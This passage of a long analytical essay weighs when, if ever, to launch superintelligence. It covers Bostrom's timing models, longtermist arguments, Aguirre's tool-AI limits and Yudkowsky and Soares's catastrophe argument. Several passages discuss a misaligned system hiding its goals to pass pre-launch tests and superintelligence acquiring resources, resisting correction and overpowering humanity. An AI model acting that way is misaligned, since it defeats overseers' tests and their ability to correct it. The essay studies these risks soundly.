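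One might object that people who reach seventy have had a full life, so the young should come first. That would favour a much later launch, since the young might lose the decades that the old have already had. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because so many bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not of how many want to live another thousand years.

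### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and get its help. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy improvements.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly from then on. A risk that starts at 50% would therefore fall by 23%, to about 39%, by the time AGI arrived. Over the next sixteen months it would fall by 48% of what remained, to about 20%, and that would be the best time to launch under the model.

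If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best policy in the model would be to build it immediately, still pause for sixteen months, and launch at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It brings the benefits five years sooner but adds six percentage points of risk.

On a simple count of lives, hurrying in this scenario is expected to lose more than it saves. Five years of deaths at the present rate come to about 310 million, while six percentage points of extinction risk amount to nearly 500 million expected deaths. The case for hurrying depends on the model's assumption of a death rate higher than today's and on people's impatience for a better life. The case for pausing once AGI exists is much stronger, because the risk falls quickly at that stage.

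Testing makes a fixed pause less attractive. Bostrom adds tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its actual risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails a fifth of the time. These tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

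A misaligned system might deliberately behave well to pass the tests. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its goals and its intelligence, and that today's models already show some awareness of their situation. If such a system behaved well throughout the pause, the tests would make people more confident without making them any safer. Bostrom's rates of 70% and 25% are assumptions about research that nobody has done yet, and deception could make them far too high.

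Bostrom's policy also requires a company to hold back a finished AGI for months or years, and requires its leaders to act on bad test results. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He would shorten the pause if nearly finished AGI made the world more dangerous, for example by helping terrorists make biological weapons. He would extend it if someone found a treatment for ageing that didn't require launching superintelligence.

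### Whether success would bring a very long life

Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is a conservative figure, because a superintelligence could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. In autumn 2026, he gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years on *The a16z Show*, a podcast from Marc Andreessen's investment firm, and added, "And that maybe is a quite conservative lower bound." IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports the interview and notes that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are possible. The longest human life on record is 122 years.

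The benefit could be much smaller. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would be 33%. In the timing model, with safety improving by 10% a year, the launch would come when the risk had fallen to about 6% instead of 19%. With Amodei's lifespan of 150, someone who now has 40 years left would have about 117, and the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would be about 66%.

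Simply doubting the 1,400-year figure makes less difference. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. The average is then 176 years, and launching now is still better than never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below 77%. But nearly all of that average comes from an unlikely outcome, so a cautious person has good reason to give it less weight.

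### Whether life expectancy is the right measure

Comparing building AGI now with never building it would also favour killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. If the survivors had 1,400 years each, the average across everyone would be 42 years, two more than people have left now.

A defender of the model could answer that a launch doesn't sacrifice some people for others, because everyone faces the same risk and hopes for the same benefit. That is a good answer if the killers choose their victims in advance. But if a fair lottery chooses them, everyone has a 3% chance of a very long life, exactly as in a launch with a 97% risk. If the lottery would be monstrous, life expectancy can't be all that matters, even in judging a launch.

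The patient in Bostrom's comparison also agrees to her operation, whereas most people would have no say in a launch. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent first, and he calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does warn that its models don't by themselves imply any particular policy. With that caveat, the models are less objectionable as a guide to each person's interests, but they don't settle who may decide to take the risk.

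Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He thinks that if you offered the average person a life of a thousand years at even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, they would think you had lost your mind. He offers no survey, but if he is right, the average person would refuse the offer. Someone who values each of her next 40 years equally, and won't take a 1% risk of losing them in exchange for the extra centuries, must value all those centuries together at less than five months of ordinary life. A few people may care that little about living longer. The others probably either disbelieve the offer or care about something besides their own lives.

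Many of them care about their children. An old man might gain from an early launch but prefer a later one for his granddaughter's sake. Bostrom replies that his granddaughter may want an earlier launch for his sake, so the two wishes roughly cancel out. That is plausible, but it covers only people who are already alive. The old man may also want his granddaughter to have children of her own, and want humanity to continue long after both of them. His granddaughter can want the same things, so these wishes don't cancel out.

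Even a person-affecting view could count such a wish, because the people who have it exist now. Suppose humanity's survival matters as much to someone as 1,400 years of her own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. Not launching then gives her 40 years of life plus the equivalent of 1,400 more, while a successful launch gives her the equivalent of 2,800. The highest risk she should accept falls from 97% to about 49%. Someone who cared more about humanity's survival than about her own would accept much less risk.

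The journalist Steven Levy raised a similar point when he interviewed Bostrom for *Wired* in May 2026. In the exchange quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom said that everyone will die if nobody builds superintelligence. Levy answered that in the pessimists' scenario nobody else would be born either. Bostrom said he had been very concerned about that, but that in his paper he considered a different question, what would be best for people alive today.

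Häggström finds this reply too convenient. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter enormously, and Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the case for speed first and leaving those generations for later. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show a mistake in Bostrom's calculations. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10*, a LessWrong post, applies the surgery comparison to someone who won't sacrifice people dying now for people who may never exist. Anyone who gives those possible people much weight needs a different calculation.

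## Future generations and the cost of extinction

If humanity goes extinct, eight billion people die and nobody is ever born again. Bostrom's 2026 case for an early launch counts only the people who die. If the people who would have been born also count, a far smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify waiting.

### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what looks like an argument for hurrying. Stars are emitting energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second's delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than ten trillion lives. If people lived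 as simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, each second's delay would prevent about 10²⁹ lives.

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible should care far more about safety than about speeding up technology, even though the reason for speed can seem overwhelming. A delay loses a little of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, and each percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation, so lowering the risk by one point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

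A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a billion. If only people alive today count, the delay would have to lower the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point, more than seven million times as much.

This conclusion depends more on how long the future lasts than on the huge number of lives it could contain. If each star could support only a thousand people, the losses from delay and extinction would shrink in the same proportion, so the trade-off between them wouldn't change. If humanity never left the Earth and survived for 100 million years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of a million years. Doubts about space travel therefore do little to weaken the case for caution.

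### The danger of waiting

Delaying superintelligence allows time to make it safer, but a nuclear war or an engineered plague could end humanity in the meantime, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent that. Binder modelled this trade-off in 2021 and found, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

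Suppose another year's work would raise the safety of a launch, meaning its chance of success, from 90% to 90.9%, a relative improvement of 1%. Waiting the year makes sense if the chance of extinction from other causes during it is below 1%.

If *p*₀ is the catastrophe probability now, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it and *λ* the background hazard, then humanity's chance of surviving until a launch at time *t* and getting through it is

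e^(−*λt*) (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

Humanity's overall chance of survival is highest if AGI is launched when the probability that it causes a catastrophe has fallen to *λ*/(*λ* + *r*). With a background hazard of 0.1% a year (*λ* = 0.001) and safety work that cuts the AGI risk by 10% a year (*r* ≈ 0.105), that threshold is 0.9%. Reaching it from a starting risk of 50% takes about 38 years. Other catastrophes have nearly a 4% chance of ending humanity during the wait, but waiting still raises the overall chance of survival from 50% to about 95%.

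Bostrom's formula for people alive today has almost the same form. The main difference is that it replaces humanity's chance of dying out with each person's yearly chance of dying, which he sets at one in forty. The table shows how much this difference matters when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Yearly danger while waiting | Risk at launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
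|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% chance of extinction | 0.09% | 38 years | 51 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |
| 1% chance of extinction | 8.7% | None | 8 years | 17 years |
| One person in forty dies | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |

Governments may also accept more risk than is best for humanity. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war that the rest of the world would survive. If its leaders care only about their own country, they will launch AGI at an extinction risk of nearly 9%, even if humanity would do better to wait until that risk is below 1%.

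In Binder's model, giving up superintelligence permanently is never the best choice. If the risk of extinction from other dangers never goes away, humanity eventually dies out, so any chance that superintelligence would end that risk is better than waiting forever. Someone who counts future generations may therefore want a delay of many decades and still reject Yampolskiy's permanent ban, unless people could end the other dangers without superintelligence.

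### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for greater wealth. He supposes that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. In the model, society should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and life more, so they eventually reach that point.

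How long society would run the AI depends on people's risk aversion, which here measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as they get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI were twice as dangerous, society shouldn't start it in either case.

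With a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. On Jones's figures, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today. In another version of the model, society must either take the whole risk at once or do without AI. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9% if AI brings growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% if it brings infinite wealth immediately.

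This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life, because a second century of good life can be worth as much as the first. If the AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

Concern for future generations can raise or lower the risk of extinction that people would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give the future more weight. If it also lengthens life, the acceptable risk can rise, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones gives the example of a world where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, so someone who counted everyone equally would accept a risk of up to 50%.

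The 50% applies only if society must choose between AI now and no AI ever, so it need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If people could instead have the longer lives fifty years later at half the risk, nearly every future generation would still get them. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk is lower may be best, and that his model leaves this option out. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting an error in August 2025, found that pausing is best in some cases.

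### Hurrying through a dangerous period

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) argues that faster growth can protect future generations. It suggests that we may live in a "time of perils", when humanity has the technology to destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As in Jones's model, richer people care more about staying alive than about buying more, so they put a growing share of their resources into safety. The risk of extinction rises, then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. Growth can't save humanity if it creates new dangers much faster than safety spending can reduce them.

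A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) models a ten-year jump in technology when the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%. The jump raises humanity's chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%, because humanity skips ten dangerous years. Stopping all progress at that point would be much worse, because the yearly risk would stay at 0.1% forever and humanity would have an even chance of dying out within about 700 years.

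Whether hurrying helps depends on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, the danger of living with existing technology such as nuclear weapons, from transition risk, the danger of introducing a new technology. Hurrying reduces state risk by shortening the dangerous period, but it doesn't reduce transition risk. Running a dangerous experiment on Monday instead of Friday doesn't make it safer, and makes it more dangerous if researchers would have used the extra days to find a fault. The risk from launching a misaligned superintelligence is mostly transition risk, so their model gives little support to hurrying the launch.

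In the latest version, a December 2025 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast if running experiments faster raises the risk more than proportionately.

Aschenbrenner's model also assumes that policy is sensible. Carl Shulman, quoted in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that the model treats the world as making a single collective decision about how much danger to accept. This is a serious problem for AI, because a company that skimps on safety can keep the profits while everyone shares the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, and say the result isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies.

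### Where the case for caution could fail

The argument for waiting decades to build AGI for the sake of future people rests on four disputed assumptions: that their lives count as much as ours, that the future would be good, that other extinction risks are small compared with AI's, and that waiting makes AI safer.

People who take a person-affecting view deny that the lives of possible people count as much as ours. Bostrom points out that any decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg. Even if later generations will be born whenever AGI is launched, they would be different individuals after an early launch than after a late one. In practice, the view therefore counts almost nobody except people already alive, so it favours launching sooner.

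Discounting the future has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year's delay loses about a hundredth of the future's value instead of a billionth, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million. But at the same rate, a death a thousand years from now counts about a twenty-thousandth as much as a death today, and it is hard to see why the date should matter that much.

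Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption because most people think this of lives today. The philosopher David Benatar rejects this assumption because he thinks coming into existence always harms a person. If he is right, future generations give us no reason to prevent extinction or to fill the galaxies, though killing the people alive now would still be terrible.

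A more common worry is that humanity might survive but have a dreadful future, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Aschenbrenner (2019), in a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, notes that his model leaves out this possibility. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has a 60% chance of leading to a wonderful future and a 40% chance of leading to one that is as bad as the other is good. On average, survival is then worth only a fifth as much as the wonderful future. Raising the chance of the wonderful future by one percentage point would do ten times as much good as lowering the extinction risk by one point. This favours a longer wait if people can use the time to make a good future more likely.

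The danger from other causes is almost entirely man-made. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. If that were the only background risk, Binder's formula would give a wait of about a century from a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a forum post, warns that a pause could leave humanity stagnating. Greater dangers of these kinds make an earlier launch better.

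The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he finds the arguments that it will end unconvincing, including Aschenbrenner's. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction continued even after a successful launch, humanity would last another thousand years on average. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten years, a millionth of the delay justified by Bostrom's figure. The strongest case for caution therefore depends on the optimistic belief that a civilisation which survives the arrival of superintelligence will be safe for a very long time.

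If safety work makes little progress, there is less to gain from waiting. Suppose it cuts the risk by 1% a year instead of 10%, with a background hazard of 0.1%. The best time to launch is then when the risk is no higher than about 9%. That means launching immediately if the risk starts at 5%, but waiting 170 years if it starts at 50%. With no progress at all, immediate launch is best in Binder's model at any risk short of certain extinction, though people could instead work on reducing the other dangers.

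Waiting could also make AI more dangerous. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists Bostrom's worries about pauses, including secret development and a build-up of computing power that makes the eventual launch more explosive. If he is right about a particular pause, people who care about future generations have more reason to oppose it than people who care only about the living.

### Choosing between the two views

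Bostrom's 2026 focus on people alive today is consistent with his earlier work. In 2003 he wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive now will live to benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives soon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) quantifies that side of the argument. In a preface to the online version, he explains that he had planned to analyse the impersonal side too, but left it for future work "which might never get done".

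The two views disagree about his policy of hurrying to AGI and then pausing. In the scenario where hurrying brings AGI five years sooner, it also adds six percentage points to the risk at launch. If the extinction risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, getting AGI five years sooner avoids only half a percentage point of that risk. Someone who counts future generations should therefore oppose hurrying but support the pause, and probably make it longer.

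A person who is unsure which view is right could multiply the value at stake on each view by the chance that the view is correct. The impersonal view would then almost always prevail. Even if she gave it only a 1% chance, the trillions of possible future people would outweigh the eight billion alive today. Many people distrust this method because it lets any theory determine their decisions if the stakes under that theory are high enough.

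She could instead give the views equal weight by scaling them so that an immediate, certain success is worth the same on both. With a starting risk of 50%, a background hazard of 0.1% and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best compromise is to launch after about 16 years, when the risk is about 9%. The best delay is 9.4 years on the person-affecting view alone and 38 years on the impersonal view alone. This scaling is a choice that doesn't follow from either view, but it keeps the launch date from depending on only one of them.

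She may do more good by making the conflict smaller. If safety work halved the risk every year, the person-affecting wait would be about four years and the impersonal wait about eight, so the gap would shrink from 28 years to less than five. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would also narrow the gap.

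## Whether the benefits need AGI

The case for building AGI assumes that people can't get its benefits from safer kinds of AI, or would have to wait much longer for them. Bostrom's heart patient accepts a dangerous operation because nothing else will save her. She would have little reason to accept it if a safer drug worked nearly as well.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, gives the most detailed alternative in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger lies in combining three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system can take a long series of actions with little supervision. A general one can handle many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for. An intelligent one matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

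AlphaFold is intelligent, but it isn't general or autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre considers such systems manageable. A system with high intelligence, generality and autonomy could replace people altogether, and he thinks nobody could reliably predict or control it. He would build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or comes with firm guarantees of human control. An "oracle", for example, might know every science extremely well but only answer questions.

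The three properties are hard to keep apart, as Aguirre admits. If an oracle gave excellent answers to "What should I do next?", anyone with access to it could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that carries out each answer, feeds back the result and submits the question again. To prevent this, the oracle's owner would have to control what other software people connected to it, which is impossible once the model is public.

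Narrow systems can also be dangerous. A model limited to virology might help someone design a plague, so Aguirre would regulate it more strictly than other narrow models.

### What the limits would allow

Aguirre would first change liability law. Developers of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Governments would then add licensing rules based on how many of the properties a system has.

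| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| Two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
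| Any number, but above the computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The computing cap is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Countries could raise the cap only by international agreement.

The cap leaves a lot of room for narrow AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fiftieth of the limit, and AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-4. But as training methods improved, governments would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same protection. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improved at that rate, after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes about 100 times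 as much computing today.

When Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025, general models still worked mostly as assistants. Companies have since made them much more autonomous, so his proposed rules for systems strong in all three properties might now apply to products on sale. He still argued for purpose-built tools in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (May 2026).

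Hendrycks's proposal of November 2026 is simpler. According to Constantin, it would pause the largest training runs indefinitely but exempt voice models and narrow models such as AlphaFold. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more secure and reliable.

Hendrycks also said that, except for Google, the companies building the most advanced models employ hardly anyone to work on medicine, because they make their money from coding. Some, he said, have one person working on it or none. The companies could answer that biologists elsewhere can use a general model without its makers' help. But if he is right, these companies do much less work on cures than their promises suggest.

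Under his plan, people would keep today's general models as well as the narrow ones. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy, because people have barely begun to use them. She doesn't estimate the size of these benefits, but she is right that people could keep using the current models without building more powerful ones.

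### Problems that persist for other reasons

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from 2025, argues that we lack good reason to expect superintelligence to solve the biggest human problems. Hunger, poverty and pollution, which Kurzweil expected it to end, persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their own short-term interests. Even a superintelligence might not find a solution that is effective, timely, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone, because there may not be one.

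Hunger, for example, persists even though the world already grows enough food for everyone. If an army is blocking the road to a starving city, a superintelligence could plan perfect food deliveries, but the army would still have to let the lorries through. The superintelligence might be able to overpower the army, but many opponents of AGI fear a machine with that much power.

But new inventions can make cooperation easier. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease kept spreading until 1977. The campaign that ended it succeeded partly because scientists had developed a freeze-dried vaccine that health workers could carry through hot countries without refrigeration. A superintelligence might invent many such things, although people developed this vaccine without one.

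The chapter goes too far when it concludes from a lack of good evidence for success that failure is much more likely. The lack of evidence makes the benefits uncertain, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely. The chapter also accepts that there are good reasons to try to build human-level AI, since it could take over dangerous and tedious work.

The argument about cooperation is weakest for ageing, because even if every government agreed to stop ageing, nobody would know how.

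### An imaginary drug

Most diseases fall between hunger and ageing, because curing them takes both new ideas and a lot of practical work. A heart drug, for example, might take 20 years to reach most of the people who need it: five for scientists to find the molecule, seven to test it in patients, two for the manufacturer to build factories, and six for health services to pay for the drug and deliver it.

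Suppose a drug takes 20 years to reach most patients, and the first five are spent finding the molecule. A narrow AI that designs molecules might cut those five years to two, reducing the total to 17. An AGI that found the molecule overnight would save only two more years, for a total of 15.

An AGI would help much more if it also shortened the later stages. If the drug it found was so effective that trials took only four years, and it cut construction to one year and delivery to four, the total would be nine years. Narrow tools could do part of this, for example by helping engineers design the factory. But delivery depends heavily on money and politics. Drugs that can cure nearly everyone with hepatitis C went on sale over a decade ago, yet the World Health Organization estimates that only about a fifth of infected people had received treatment by the end of 2022.

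The advantage of AGI is larger when discovery is the hard part. Suppose scientists with narrow tools would need 20 years to find a treatment for ageing, an AGI would need five, and the later stages would take equally long in both cases. The AGI would bring the treatment 15 years sooner. If the treatment prevented nearly all deaths, that would save about 900 million lives at today's death rate. Raising the probability of catastrophe by eleven percentage points would cause roughly the same number of expected deaths among people alive now.

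Supporters of AGI don't have to show that its benefits are impossible to get in any other way. They can argue that the alternatives are too slow to be worth the reduction in risk. Aguirre concedes that without AGI "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases", and that this is a real drawback. But he thinks cures would be of little use if AI caused a war or the collapse of society. He adds that humanity can still build AGI once it is safe, and that almost everyone would then share the rewards. That is true if future generations count, but people who die during the wait would miss those rewards.

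### Where general systems do better

General systems have sometimes overtaken specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They solved four of the six problems, taking up to three days on some. In 2025 a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of six within the contest's time limit of nine hours over two days. DeepMind had given it extra training in mathematics, so the result also supports Aguirre's suggested compromise of devoting half the computing budget to general training and half to a speciality.

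Even a narrow job can require broad knowledge. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road knows that a child may run after it, and Aguirre accepts that self-driving cars need a lot of this kind of knowledge to be reliable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI working on a scientific problem, by contrast, mainly has to understand the problem's immediate context and doesn't need a thorough knowledge of unrelated subjects such as vegetables and politics. That seems right for predicting the shape of a protein, but it is less convincing for ageing, which affects every organ and involves many branches of biology.

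*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes getting this breadth from groups of specialised models that work together. But a group that could do everything an AGI can, with nobody directing it, would have all three properties Aguirre warns about. He would allow such groups only if people kept control of the important decisions.

That condition may limit what the systems can discover. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, because a system that finds what people have missed must be free to decide what is worth investigating. If this is right, an obedient oracle could answer biologists' questions about ageing but might never suggest better ones. A biologist could ask it for better questions, though, so the argument doesn't show that it would have to act on its own.

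A striking scientific result of 2026 came from an AI system that worked with a lot of autonomy. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down this way. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

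The account of how the agents found the proof comes from the company, but outsiders can check the proof. Mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they believed it was technically correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted it in the first days after the announcement.

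The result is weaker evidence that science needs AGI. Mathematicians already expected this to be the next of the institute's problems to be solved, and OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related one. The agents may have saved mathematicians only a few years. According to NPR, the 166-page proof is also so hard to read that mathematicians have learned very little from it. That would matter less for a drug, which can cure people even if nobody knows how it works. But trials of a treatment for ageing could take decades, whereas a computer can check a proof in Lean quickly.

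Aguirre's limit on running speed would probably have allowed this work. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), or roughly 400,000 a second. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, writing them would have taken about 10¹⁸ operations a second, a hundredth of the limit. His cap on training computation might have ruled out the model, but OpenAI doesn't publish how much it uses. His licensing rules would also probably require government approval for a system that can run 10,000 agents for days.

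Rodriguez reports that OpenAI also claims its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. But faster AI research helps patients only if the resulting models are good at medicine.

Very fast economic growth is the promised benefit that most clearly needs AGI. A tool makes a worker more productive but still needs the worker, so the number of workers limits total output. A system that does whole jobs by itself removes that limit. Aguirre would give up that growth because he expects such systems to push down wages and leave most people with little power.

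### Evidence that would help

Researchers could test how much medicine gains from more autonomous AI. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) distinguishes expert tools, research assistants and autonomous scientific partners. A funder could give each kind to a different group of similar laboratories working on the same diseases, and count how many of their drugs later succeed in trials. Counting papers would be much less useful, since AI can produce them in huge numbers. If the laboratories with assistants did as well as those with autonomous partners, the extra autonomy would add risk without producing more successful drugs.

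The laboratories could also record how long each drug was delayed by a lack of new ideas, trial patients, or money. If most of the delay came from a shortage of patients and money, better ideas alone would save little time. Companies could provide some evidence now by publishing how many staff and how much computing they devote to medicine.

The most useful early evidence on ageing would come from animals. If scientists using narrow tools found a treatment that greatly extended the healthy lives of old mice, and then old dogs, a human treatment would look much more achievable without AGI. If they made little progress while more general systems found promising treatments, the case for AGI would be stronger. Mice live for only two or three years, so the first results could arrive fairly soon, but many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

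## The argument that it would end in catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. They don't make this claim about today's chatbots.

### The premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so they don't choose the goals a system ends up with.
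2. The goals a superintelligence acquires in training will differ from ours.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win.
5. Nobody could undo the first failure.
6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence this way, everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider most of these steps close to certain. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the same case by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, says a superintelligence would "very likely" pursue long-term goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. The institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

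They are much less certain about how it would happen. A beginner playing Stockfish, the strongest chess program, can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing.

### Goals that nobody chose

To build a language model, developers write a training program that makes a huge number of small adjustments to the numbers in a neural network so that its answers score better. Nobody writes down what the model should care about. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who compares the developers' part to "designing the principle of evolution". According to The Washington Times (2026), Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said models misbehave "frequently" and "severely" because people can't program them to behave in a particular way.

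A good trainer can produce a reliable guide dog without designing its brain. AI developers have some advantages over a dog trainer, since they can test a model in millions of situations and adjust its network directly. So they may have a lot of influence over a system's goals without choosing each one.

MIRI responds by comparing training an AI system to training a tiger. A tiger trained not to eat you has learned to connect certain actions with certain results, but it still doesn't care whether you live. It may behave very differently when it is hungry enough, or when it realises that you can't whip it once you are dead. The comparison illustrates how good behaviour can mislead a trainer, but it doesn't show that AI systems are more like tigers than like guide dogs.

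MIRI compares AI training with human evolution to argue that a superintelligence's goals would differ from ours. Natural selection rewarded only reproduction, but it gave us a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served people well until they invented foods like doughnuts. Similarly, a model trained to get high ratings might acquire a different goal that produces high ratings during training but different behavior afterwards.

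Goertzel's complaint that pessimists treat possible outcomes as likely ones applies to this step. MIRI replies that a bad outcome is likely even if nobody can predict the details. It argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life, so we should expect it to have one of those, just as we should expect a lottery ticket to lose.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the number of possible outcomes doesn't determine how likely each one is. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, for example, but training produces language models that reliably write sentences.

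Pessimists have a good answer to this example, which is that developers can check whether a model writes sentences but not what it would do if it could overpower them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, an essay that supports the pessimists, points out that a system's behaviour leaves many details of its goals undetermined.

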